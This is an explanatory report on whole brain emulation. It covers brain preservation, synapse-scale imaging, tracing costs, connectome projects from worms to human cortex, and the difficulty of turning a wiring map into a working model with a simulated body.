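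The respondents were less worried about storage. Sixteen of the 22 thought it likely or very likely that a brain fixed promptly by perfusion would still be traceable after 50 years in fixative in a refrigerator. Only six thought it likely or very likely that soaking a brain in fixative would preserve all its wiring, while eight thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

### Imaging at the scale of synapses

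The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To map them, researchers need voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, about 10 to 20 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so nearly all existing maps come from electron microscopes.

In serial electron microscopy, technicians stain the fixed tissue with heavy metals and embed it in plastic before slicing it. The metals bind to membranes, so the images show the outline of every cell, including glia. Some machines image the exposed face of a block and then shave it off, which keeps the layers aligned but allows only one chance to image each layer. Others collect the slices on tape, so researchers can image any part again in more detail.

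These images contain very little chemical information. They do not show which receptors or ion channels a synapse has, and they show little of neuropeptide signalling, which was important in the worm experiments. Gap junctions are also usually hard to identify.

Electron microscopes have become much faster. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that imaging 10 cubic millimetres would take about 200 years on a microscope that recorded a million voxels per second. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current machines with 91 parallel beams average 100 to 200 million voxels per second, including stoppages. At the higher rate, one machine could image the same block in about 15 months. Current machines are still slower than the billion voxels per second that Sandberg and Bostrom thought machines with 1,000 beams could reach within ten years.

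Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Technicians infuse the fixed tissue with a gel, attach the tissue's proteins to the gel, loosen the tissue so that it can stretch, and add water, which makes the gel swell by about the same factor in every direction. The effective resolution is the microscope's resolution divided by the expansion factor, so a 16-fold expansion improves a resolution of 250 nanometres to about 16 nanometres.

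Tavakoli and colleagues expanded pieces of mouse cortex about 16-fold in 2025 and traced the neurons roughly as accurately as electron microscopy would allow. Their images had a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They also labelled chosen proteins with fluorescent antibodies, which let them tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and see gap junctions between astrocytes. Another group has labelled more than 20 proteins in one specimen by staining it repeatedly. Being able to label proteins is an advantage for emulation, though 20 is a small fraction of those that may matter. Uneven swelling can also distort the wiring, and is harder to prevent in larger samples.

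X-ray microscopes can image thicker pieces of tissue, which would reduce cutting. One group has resolved single synapses this way in a small sample. The largest X-ray project plans to scan a whole human brain, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses.

### Tracing and proofreading

Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake: it can split one neuron into several pieces or merge different neurons into one. Even rare mistakes are a serious problem, because a single millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 layers if each is 20 nanometres thick. Suppose the software has a probability $p$ of making a mistake at each layer, independently of the others. The chance that it follows the whole millimetre correctly is

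$$(1-p)^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-50{,}000p}.$$

Tracing an axon over this distance succeeds about 61% of the time with one mistake per 100,000 layers, and less than 1% of the time with one per 10,000. Some human axons run hundreds of times further, from the cortex to the lower spinal cord.

People therefore have to proofread the results. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it takes about 40 hours to correct the nearby axon branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of large cell, in a sample of mouse cortex. At 10 dollars an hour, this costs 400 dollars. These neurons are among the hardest to trace, but better images can help. Proofreading similar axons was about five times as efficient in a newer sample of mouse hippocampus.

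Software may reduce the work further. PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, generates many possible ways to join the fragments and uses a second model to rate how plausible the resulting neurons' shapes are. Its developers reported in a 2025 preprint that it increased proofreading throughput 84-fold. If the same improvement applied to the 400-dollar neuron, the cost would fall to about 5 dollars. But the developers measured the improvement on high-quality electron microscope images, and it may be smaller for other data.

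Protein barcodes could make perfect tracing unnecessary. Researchers use viruses to carry genes for several marker proteins into a living brain. Each neuron receives a random selection of the genes and fills with the matching proteins, which antibodies later reveal under the microscope. If an axon disappears in a damaged slice, software can look for the same combination of proteins on the other side. The non-profit E11 Bio tested this with 18 proteins in mouse hippocampus and found that automatic tracing was eight times as accurate as with a single colour.

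Eighteen proteins allow at most $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, combinations, which is far fewer than the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. But many neurons can share a barcode without causing confusion, as long as they are far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a code of 25 proteins, which allows about 34 million combinations. If a human neuron connects to around 4,000 others and all combinations are equally common, the chance that it shares a barcode with one of its partners is roughly

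$$\frac{4{,}000}{2^{25}} \approx 0.012\%.$$

Across 80 billion neurons, this gives about 10 million ambiguous cases, in line with their estimate. Software could use the neurons' positions to resolve some of these.

Getting the genes into the neurons is a bigger problem. Even one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and a neuron that receives no genes has no barcode. Neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. The technique therefore cannot help anyone whose brain is already in storage.

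### From worms to pieces of human brain

The first connectome was the 1986 wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues traced its roughly 300 neurons by hand, combining images from several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost at $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, or about $5 million in total.

It took nearly 40 years to get from there to the brain of an adult fruit fly. The FlyWire project published its map of a female fly's brain in 2024, after years of digital tracing, and several working models are now based on that map. In 2025, another team mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Researchers have also imaged the whole brains of young zebrafish, and people are now proofreading the traced neurons.

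| Sample | Neurons | Synapses | Progress by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | About 300 | Several thousand | Complete, in about ten worms |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Complete and proofread |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | 523 million | More than 1,700 axons proofread |
| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons proofread |

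The recent zebrafish projects cost about 100 dollars per neuron, around 165 times less than mapping the worm cost. That price may not hold for mammals, because their neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, so they take longer to proofread.

The mouse sample comes from the MICrONS consortium, which recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living animal before imaging the tissue. The sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have proofread less than 2% of its neurons. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

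The human sample, which Shapson-Coe and colleagues described in 2024, is about 0.00007% of a brain. Experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron they proofread. Many neurons are also incomplete because their branches continue past the edge of the sample.

### The size of a human map

A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres, or $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ cubic nanometres. With voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, a full scan would contain

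$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{24}}{5 \times 5 \times 50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{21}$$

voxels. (Sandberg and Bostrom give this number in one place and $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ in another, but only the lower one fits a brain of 1.4 litres.) At one byte per voxel, the images would take up 1.1 zettabytes, or 1.1 billion terabytes.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data, using voxels 10 nanometres across and two bytes for each. They put the world's total digital storage capacity in 2025 at around 16 zettabytes. The existing human sample supports their estimate for the brain. It produced 1.4 petabytes from 1.05 cubic millimetres, which scales up to about 1.9 zettabytes for a whole brain.

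One compression method shrinks electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the human dataset to around 20 exabytes. Large data centres can already hold several exabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that researchers could save more space by deleting images once software had traced them. Zanichelli and colleagues prefer to keep enough of the early data to show the insides of cells, in case an emulation needs that detail.

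Adding chemical information by imaging 30 labelled proteins separately would require about 30 times as much data, or some 60 to 80 zettabytes before compression.

A microscope that images 200 million voxels per second would take about 180,000 years to scan a human brain, so finishing in a decade would require 18,000 microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that only a tenth of the brain might need the highest resolution, since coarser images would be enough for the insides of cell bodies and for many long-distance fibres. In that case, about 1,800 microscopes could do the detailed imaging in ten years.

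### The cost of a complete map

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research, published an estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. According to Asimov Press, the estimate was $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for proofreading, which works out to $100 to $300 per neuron for proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues say only that proofreading a mouse brain would cost more than $1 billion.

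According to the same Asimov Press essay, expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER now make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron.

The proofreading estimate is plausible if PATHFINDER works as well across a whole brain as it did in tests. The essay gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If these are hours of human work, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours. At 10 dollars an hour, that would cost 74 million dollars and leave only 26 million for preparing and imaging the brain. Barcodes might reduce the proofreading further.

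But nobody has shown that the three advances work together. PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement came from electron microscope images, while the cheaper imaging depends on expanded tissue and light microscopes. Tavakoli and colleagues took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of expanded cortex. A mouse brain is 500,000 times larger, so at that speed the project would need about 75 microscopes running continuously for five years. That many microscopes may be affordable, but technicians would also have to cut and expand the entire brain without losing or badly distorting any of it. E11 Bio's test covered only about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a whole-brain project would need barcodes in nearly every neuron.

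A rough way to scale these figures up is to assume that imaging costs grow in proportion to volume and proofreading costs in proportion to the number of neurons. A human brain has about 2,800 times the volume of a mouse brain and 1,230 times as many neurons.

| Estimate | Mouse | Human, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimate, imaging | 200–300 million dollars | 560–840 billion dollars |
| 2023 estimate, proofreading | 7–21 billion dollars | 9–26 trillion dollars |
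| Later claim, everything | 100 million dollars | 120–280 billion dollars |

The range in the last row comes from scaling the total by neuron count or by volume. All the human figures could be too high, because software and microscopes will probably keep improving, or too low, because human axons are longer, with more chances for mistakes.

Zanichelli and colleagues use $100 billion as a budget threshold for a human connectome, or about $1.20 per neuron. They project that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030. For that to happen, the cost would have to fall much faster than it has in the past, and the projection would have to hold for mammalian neurons, which are harder to trace than those of worms, flies and young fish.

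A single map might be enough for the speed-up argument, even if it cost 100 billion dollars, because people could copy a working emulation as often as they liked. But anyone hoping to survive as an emulation would need a map of their own brain, and a copy might not count as survival.

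## Can a wiring map be turned into a working model?

A connectome lacks most of the numbers a model needs. Modellers also have to find out how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits, how long its signals take, how readily each neuron fires, and how all of this changes with experience.

### One neuron in equations

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest spiking units. Excitatory input raises its voltage, which otherwise leaks back towards a resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this unit for all 127,400 neurons in a model of the fruit fly's brain. Between spikes, the voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ and its synaptic input $g_i$ follow

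$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}.$$

When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps after a short delay by

$$w_{ji} = s_j \, n_{ji} \, W,$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ excites and −1 if it inhibits, and $W$ is the strength of a single synapse.

| Quantity | Value in the fly model | Where it comes from |
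|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses, $n_{ji}$ | Different for each pair | The images |
| Sign, $s_j$ | +1 or −1 for each neuron | Software's prediction of the neurotransmitter, plus an assumption about its effect |
| Strength of one synapse, $W$ | 0.275 mV | Fitted by the researchers |
| Delay | 1.8 ms | Earlier research |
| Decay time of input, $\tau$ | 5 ms | Earlier research |
| Leak time, $T$ | 20 ms | Earlier research |
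| Resting and reset voltages | −52 mV each | Earlier research |
| Threshold | −45 mV | Earlier research |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms | Earlier research |
| Learning rule | None | |

The images directly supply only the first row. $W$ is the model's one free parameter, and it determines how much input a neuron needs before it fires. If $N$ excitatory synapses act at once on a resting neuron, its voltage rises by at most

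$$N W \left(\frac{\tau}{T}\right)^{T/(T-\tau)} \approx 0.043N \text{ mV}.$$

The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so the neuron needs about 160 synapses to act together.

Real neurons differ from one another. Giving each of the fly's neurons its own value for the five quantities that describe it (the two voltages, the threshold, the leak time and the pause) would take about 637,000 numbers. Giving each of the fly's 50 million synapses its own strength, delay and decay time would take another 150 million. The researchers adjusted one number because they assumed the rest were the same everywhere. At three numbers per synapse, a human brain with $10^{14}$ synapses would need $3 \times 10^{14}$ numbers.

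Learning adds another unknown. A general learning rule has the form

$$\frac{dw_{ji}}{dt} = L(\text{activity of } j,\ \text{activity of } i,\ \text{neuromodulators},\ w_{ji}).$$

At best, a scan of a dead brain gives the value of $w_{ji}$ at one moment. It does not show how fast $w_{ji}$ was changing or what would have changed it, so modellers have to find $L$ in living tissue.

### Many settings, one rhythm

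Modellers cannot identify these unknown numbers just by searching for values that make a circuit work, because more than one set of values can work. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, showed this even for a very small circuit, the few neurons that produce the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern in the nervous system of a crustacean's stomach.

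They reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses, and chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse. They then simulated all $5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000$ combinations and compared 15 features of each circuit's rhythm, such as the length of each burst of spikes, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits (2.2%), all 15 features fell within the normal range for real lobsters.

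The successful circuits had little else in common. One synapse nearly always had to be weak, but each of the others could have any strength the researchers tried, from zero to the maximum. Circuits with identical synapses could also produce very different rhythms if their neurons had different internal properties. So even a perfect map that included the strength of every synapse would not have been enough to predict the rhythm.

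A follow-up, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), examined 100 circuits that had different settings but similar outputs. The rhythm was more robust to changes in the synapses than to changes in the neurons themselves. This is unfortunate for emulation, because a connectome contains much more information about synapses than about the ion channels that shape a neuron's behavior.

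Two circuits that behave alike may behave differently when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current can expose differences between apparently identical circuits. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very differently and unpredictably to the same change.

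Because many settings produce normal behavior, it is easier to build a model that behaves normally but harder to tell whether the model is right. Any of the 452,516 circuits might be good enough for a species-generic emulation of the lobster's rhythm. An individual emulation would need a circuit that also responds to heat, drugs and injury as a particular lobster would.

### What a few recordings can add

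*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies the problem mathematically. It uses one artificial network, the teacher, to represent a brain whose connectome is known. A second network, the student, has the same connections but different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity and found that sharing a connectome was often not enough to make the two networks behave alike.

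Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can be enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's, according to the abstract of a van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) on the same work. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

This is encouraging, but the recordings determine only the activity, and the lobster circuits show that circuits with matching activity can have different parameters. The student also starts with the right kind of equations and needs only the right parameter values. A model of a real brain may leave out a whole process, such as the worm's neuropeptide signals, and adjusting its parameters may hide the omission without correcting it.

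### A whole fly brain

Shiu and colleagues tested their fly model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The researchers set $W$ so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times per second would drive MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then kept $W$ fixed and made predictions about other neurons.

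The wiring matters in this model. With the real connectome, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the neurons activated it in only 1 of 100 simulations.

The reported accuracy of over 90% comes from a screen of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, and it measures only how often the model correctly predicted whether activating a given type would activate MN9. In the model, the researchers made each type fire 50 times per second and checked whether MN9 fired at all. In real flies, they activated the same neurons with light and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

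| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most of the types did not lift the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types that did, with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues also report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were correct, or 84% excluding the screen.

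Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Experiments confirmed this. A separate test on grooming involved two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that connected directly to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, which nobody could have told from the synapse counts alone.

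The model wrongly predicted that a neuron called Phantom would have no effect on MN9. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which lets neurons further along the pathway fire. This cannot happen in the model because every neuron is silent until excited, so there is no activity to inhibit. The model also failed on a neuron called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides.

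Another weakness is that the model relies on assumptions about whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. About 24% of fly neurons use glutamate, which can do either depending on the receptor, and Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

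The model also leaves out gap junctions, hunger, learning and the shapes of neurons. Its developers do not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate, so they interpret only broad differences between conditions. It is a good model of which neurons can drive which others along short paths from the senses to the muscles, but it has not been shown to reproduce a fly's ongoing brain activity.

### Letting the task set the numbers

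In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used a different method to find the missing values. The part of the fly's brain that detects motion repeats almost the same circuit across the field of view. They modeled it with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type were identical, and that connections between the same two types differed only in the number of synapses. That left 734 unknown parameters, two for each type of neuron and one for each kind of connection.

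They set these parameters with machine learning, without fitting them to recordings from flies. They gave the model scenes from an animated film as input and adjusted the parameters until a small decoding network could estimate, from the model's activity, how things in the scene were moving. The decoder received activity from only one moment at a time, so the model itself had to compare past and present. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting values and compared the ten best models with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies.

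For 32 of the cell types, scientists already knew whether they respond more to light or to dark. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are the cells that detect the direction of motion, with T4 responding to bright edges and T5 to dark ones.

Both the map and the training were necessary. Models with the full map but random values for the unknown parameters predicted the light and dark preferences well but predicted direction poorly. When the researchers merged the cell types into just three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the trained models performed no better than random ones.

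Even so, the map and the task did not determine a unique model. Across the full set of 50 models, one type of cell, T4c, preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. Real T4c cells prefer upward motion. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models that preferred downward motion were only 0.4% worse at the task than those that preferred upward motion. But measuring the direction preference of T4c alone was enough to pick out the right group, and the models in that group were also right about two other cell types that feed into T4c. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory predicts this kind of benefit.

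Lappalainen and colleagues also tested their approach on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they knew every true value. They gave a new network the same connections and trained it on the same task. When the original network had only 10% of its possible connections, the median correlation between matching neurons was 0.85. With 80%, it was only 0.38, because a network with more connections can do the task in more ways. Adding even rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. This is a strong reason to collect molecular data that could reveal synapse strength.

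It would be hard to extend this method to a person. Researchers knew what the fly's motion circuit was for, but nobody can write down the task of a whole human brain, which does many things with the same neurons. The method also assumes that connections of the same kind differ only in their synapse counts, which is reasonable for a repeating visual circuit but less so for memory. If learning has given two neurons of the same type synapses of different strengths, a model that averages over types will erase the difference.

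In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Sebastian Seung (2024) used connectivity in the fly's visual system, without training a model, to predict that six cell types help the fly see shapes and signal the orientation of what it sees. Researchers can test this by recording from the cells. If the predictions hold, they would show that an expert can sometimes infer a circuit's function from its wiring, but not that software could do the same for every circuit in a brain.

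### Wiring and activity from one mouse

The fly models combine a map from one animal with experiments on others, whereas the MICrONS recordings and map come from the same mouse. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026), the dataset now includes nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons with known positions, connections and activity. Researchers can use it to test how well a mammalian neuron's wiring predicts its activity.

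The dataset cannot yet support an emulation of even this small piece of brain, because many of the tissue's inputs come from outside it and most of its axons still need proofreading. Modellers have instead used the data to design artificial networks. Networks that start with wiring based on the mouse brain outperform unconstrained ones on decision-making tasks, but that does not show that they work the way the mouse's brain did.

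Other mouse models rely more on typical values. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes a 2020 model of about 52,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Its builders combined data from many experiments and adjusted the connections until the model's firing resembled recordings. An Allen Institute article from May 2026 mentions a 230,000-neuron model of a column of visual cortex, about 0.3% of a mouse brain.

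### Why worms are still hard

Sceptics of brain emulation often point out that biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. In the 2010s the OpenWorm project combined the worm's wiring with models of ion channels and the mechanics of its body. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, also links the brain to a simulated body and can crawl. Schons considers both remarkable given their small budgets, but says their behaviour is limited in range and often inaccurate.

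The worm is hard to model from its wiring partly because its neurons also signal outside that wiring, as Randi and colleagues found. Most worm neurons also signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so a standard spiking model does not suit them. Lappalainen and colleagues could describe 45,669 neurons with 734 parameters because the fly's visual circuit repeats 721 times. The worm has few copies of each type of neuron, so a model of its 300 or so neurons can't share parameters to the same extent.

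The worm and fly models were tested very differently, so the results don't show that flies are easier to model. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron would respond to each of the others, across most pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether one neuron would activate another in circuits that biologists already understood well. Nobody knows how the fly model would do on the worm's test, but Shiu and colleagues' doubts about its firing rates suggest that it would do badly.

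The attempts to emulate the worm so far are therefore good evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that emulation is impossible. Few people have worked on the problem, and the recordings and tools needed for a serious attempt are recent.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The largest attempts to simulate mammalian brains began without a synapse-level map. The Blue Brain Project started in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which had related goals, started in 2013 with a budget of roughly 1 billion euros over a decade.

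Schons says this work produced useful tools and data, but that several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Blue Brain published models of parts of the rat brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons. That is about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain if, as Schons says, rats have roughly three times as many neurons as mice. Neither project emulated a whole rodent or human brain.

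Without a map, the modellers had to assume which neurons connect, so their models could show what a typical piece of rat cortex might do, but not what any particular rat's brain would do. The disappointing results are weak evidence about what modellers could achieve with a complete map. They do show that more computing power and more detailed simulated neurons cannot make up for missing measurements, only some of which a complete map would supply.

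### The recording gap

Modellers could avoid much of this guesswork if they could record every neuron in a brain and fit the model to the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has detected single spikes in more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Each method of recording neural activity limits either how many neurons it can cover or how precisely it can time their spikes. Electrodes detect individual spikes but reach only several thousand neurons. Calcium imaging, which uses proteins that glow when a neuron is active, has covered nearly the whole brain of young zebrafish and about a million neurons in the mouse cortex. But calcium rises and falls more slowly than voltage, so spikes that come close together blur into one signal. Voltage imaging can resolve single spikes and has reached tens of thousands of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate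 that the amount of data researchers can record has increased about a hundredfold since 2008.

Schons estimates that the largest share of neurons anyone has recorded at single-cell resolution is about 80% in young zebrafish, 50% in *C. elegans*, 2% in mice, 1% in fruit flies and practically none in humans. Many of these recordings are also too short or too slow. He thinks good recordings of whole small insect brains may come soon, but those of whole mouse brains may not come until late this century, if at all.

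Scanners that work from outside the skull do not supply the missing synapse values. The Stanford project that The Transmitter reported on in November 2026 plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people, using magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood oxygen and flow, and magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields from the combined activity of many neurons. A model could predict these signals very accurately and still have the wrong value for every synapse, because vast numbers of different combinations of values would produce the same averages.

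### Ways round the gap

For a human brain, modellers will have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and molecules, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They plan to start with worms, flies and young fish, to develop a rule that converts an image of a synapse or neuron into the numbers a model needs. The rule should be able to predict the activity of an animal that was not used to develop it. To be useful for humans, it would also have to work in a species it was not fitted to, since human brains have cell types that flies and fish lack. The 12,000 matched neurons from MICrONS would be a good place to test this.

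Better molecular imaging should make the rule easier to find. For example, labels for particular receptors would help with cases like glutamate in the fly. The main test is whether the labels predict the strength that electrodes measure at the same synapse, and do so much better than the synapse's size or the number of synapses alone.

Another approach, suggested by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, is to record a small part of the brain and use the wiring to infer the rest. Researchers could test such a model on neurons they had recorded but not used to fit it. They would also need to test it while the animal was doing something new, because a model can fit the patterns of one situation without capturing what causes them. Even a million neurons, about the most anyone has recorded in a mouse, would be only 0.001% of a human brain, and nobody has shown that such a small share would be enough.

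Researchers can learn more from each recording if they also switch neurons on or off. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using such experiments, guided by the connectome, to estimate how strongly each neuron in the fly affects the others. Its analysis suggests that much of the fly's brain activity divides into small, nearly independent circuits, which would make these effects easier to estimate. But this finding comes from a simplified model of the wiring, and experiments have yet to confirm it.

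A model from this kind of work should be able to predict the effects of disturbances that weren't used to build it. Some early support comes from mice. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports that adding some realistic features, such as spikes and separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, can improve predictions of what happens when researchers switch neurons on or off with light. Tests should disturb groups of neurons as well as single ones. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sets of neurons that are sufficient for a model to work, allows for neurons that are dispensable one at a time but necessary together, and these would all look unimportant if researchers only silenced them individually.

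*ApproxBrain* also checks whether a result holds across different fits, because relying on one set of fitted values is risky. Modellers can do this for any connectome, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with their 50 models. A prediction about a neuron is more credible if all the fits agree on it, and a neuron they disagree about is a good one to record next. Fits that agree can still all be wrong, because they may share a mistake such as leaving out neuropeptides.

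According to the Allen Institute article, scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains in three to eight years. That seems optimistic for the fly, given how little of its brain anyone has recorded at the level of single cells. Even if it happens, a human emulation would face a further problem, because researchers can breed flies whose neurons respond to light and repeat an experiment on hundreds of them, but they cannot do this with a person. Someone whose brain is already in storage can provide no recordings, so every number specific to that person would have to come from the preserved tissue.

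Researchers could first test whether this is possible using living brain tissue that surgeons remove during operations. They could record how its neurons respond to electric current and to one another, then preserve and image the same piece. They would then check whether a rule developed in other tissue could predict the recordings from the images. This would test the rule on individual cells and local synapses, but it could not show whether the rule was accurate enough to recover a memory.

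## Would an emulated brain need a body and a world?

A brain model could run for a short time with almost no body, but a human mind probably couldn't stay healthy that way. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose three linked programs that model the brain, the body and the environment.

Suppose an emulated person reaches for a cup. The brain model produces the spikes that would have travelled to the arm muscles. The body model turns these spikes into muscle contractions and moves the arm. The environment model works out what the hand touches, how the cup moves, and what light and sound reach the body. The body model converts all this into spikes in the sensory nerves and adds signals from inside the body, such as the position of the arm and the level of glucose in the blood. It passes these signals to the brain model, and the cycle repeats.

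Let $O$ be the brain model's output and $I$ its input, as in the definition of emulation, and let $B$ and $E$ be the states of the body and the environment. One cycle is then

$$B(t+1) = P(B(t), O(t), E(t)), \qquad E(t+1) = Q(E(t), B(t)),$$

$$I(t+1) = S(B(t+1), E(t+1)),$$

where $P$ moves the body, $Q$ updates the world and $S$ produces the sensory signals. The brain's output now helps to determine its next input, so a small error in any of the three models can grow from one cycle to the next.

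A robot could replace the simulated body and world. The body model would then only translate between spikes and the robot's motors and sensors, and the computer running the brain could be somewhere else. With a simulated body, outsiders could most easily make contact through the environment model, appearing in it as voices, screens or other people.

### Adequate and convincing bodies

Sandberg and Bostrom call a body or environment adequate if it provides enough of the right signals for the emulation to function and act, and convincing if it feels nearly or exactly like the original. They think existing game engines could provide an adequate world of sight and sound for testing. A person could perhaps adapt to such a world, but would probably find it confining. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect convincing environments to matter mainly for long-term mental health.

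A simulated world can be convincing without being accurate in every detail. In one experiment, people accepted 20% changes in the length of objects they weren't paying attention to, and 3% changes in objects they were.

Even seemingly simple actions like standing and walking may need a fairly complex model of the body, because they depend on constant exchanges between nerves, muscles and the ground. A new emulation might have to practise with its body before it could use it well.

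### What a scan of the brain leaves out

The spinal cord's circuits for standing and stepping can learn, so a scan that stops at the base of the skull would lose some of a person's control over their body. Modellers could attach a generic cord, scanned from someone else, and let the brain adapt to it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this might take months of subjective time, as rehabilitation does after an injury, and the simulated body would be practically paralysed in the meantime. They regard this as a threat to the emulation's usefulness but not to its identity, because people with spinal injuries remain the same people.

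Scanning the person's own spinal cord would be better, if it has been preserved. The roadmap's figure of 13.5 million neurons for the cord has no source, but even ten times as many would add less than 0.2% to the brain's neuron count.

In flies, a lot of the control of behaviour seems to lie outside the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, and reports that many local circuits work together to coordinate behaviour.

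The retina is also outside a brain-only scan. It processes images before the optic nerve carries them to the brain, so a model has to turn light into the pattern of spikes the brain normally receives. This is one of the more manageable gaps, because scientists can reach the retina easily and already understand it fairly well. Less information is available about the clusters of neurons that help regulate the heart, gut and other organs. A body model would also have to imitate stretch sensors in the lungs, muscles and tendons.

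Blood chemistry affects the brain through nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. People rarely notice these effects until a region such as the hypothalamus produces hunger or thirst. The body's metabolism involves about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, and a model would need to include those that pass from the blood into the brain. The levels of most of these change over seconds or longer, so simulating them would take little computing. Simple models can already simulate blood oxygen accurately, which might be enough to make an emulation feel the effects of exertion. If a model also had to include interactions between the body's proteins, there would be about 650,000 to simulate.

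### How long could a mind go without input?

Sandberg and Bostrom write that a lack of sensation or movement appears to cause intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. They cite only one study for this, by Zubek and MacNeill in 1966, which is weak support for a claim about how long a mind can last without either.

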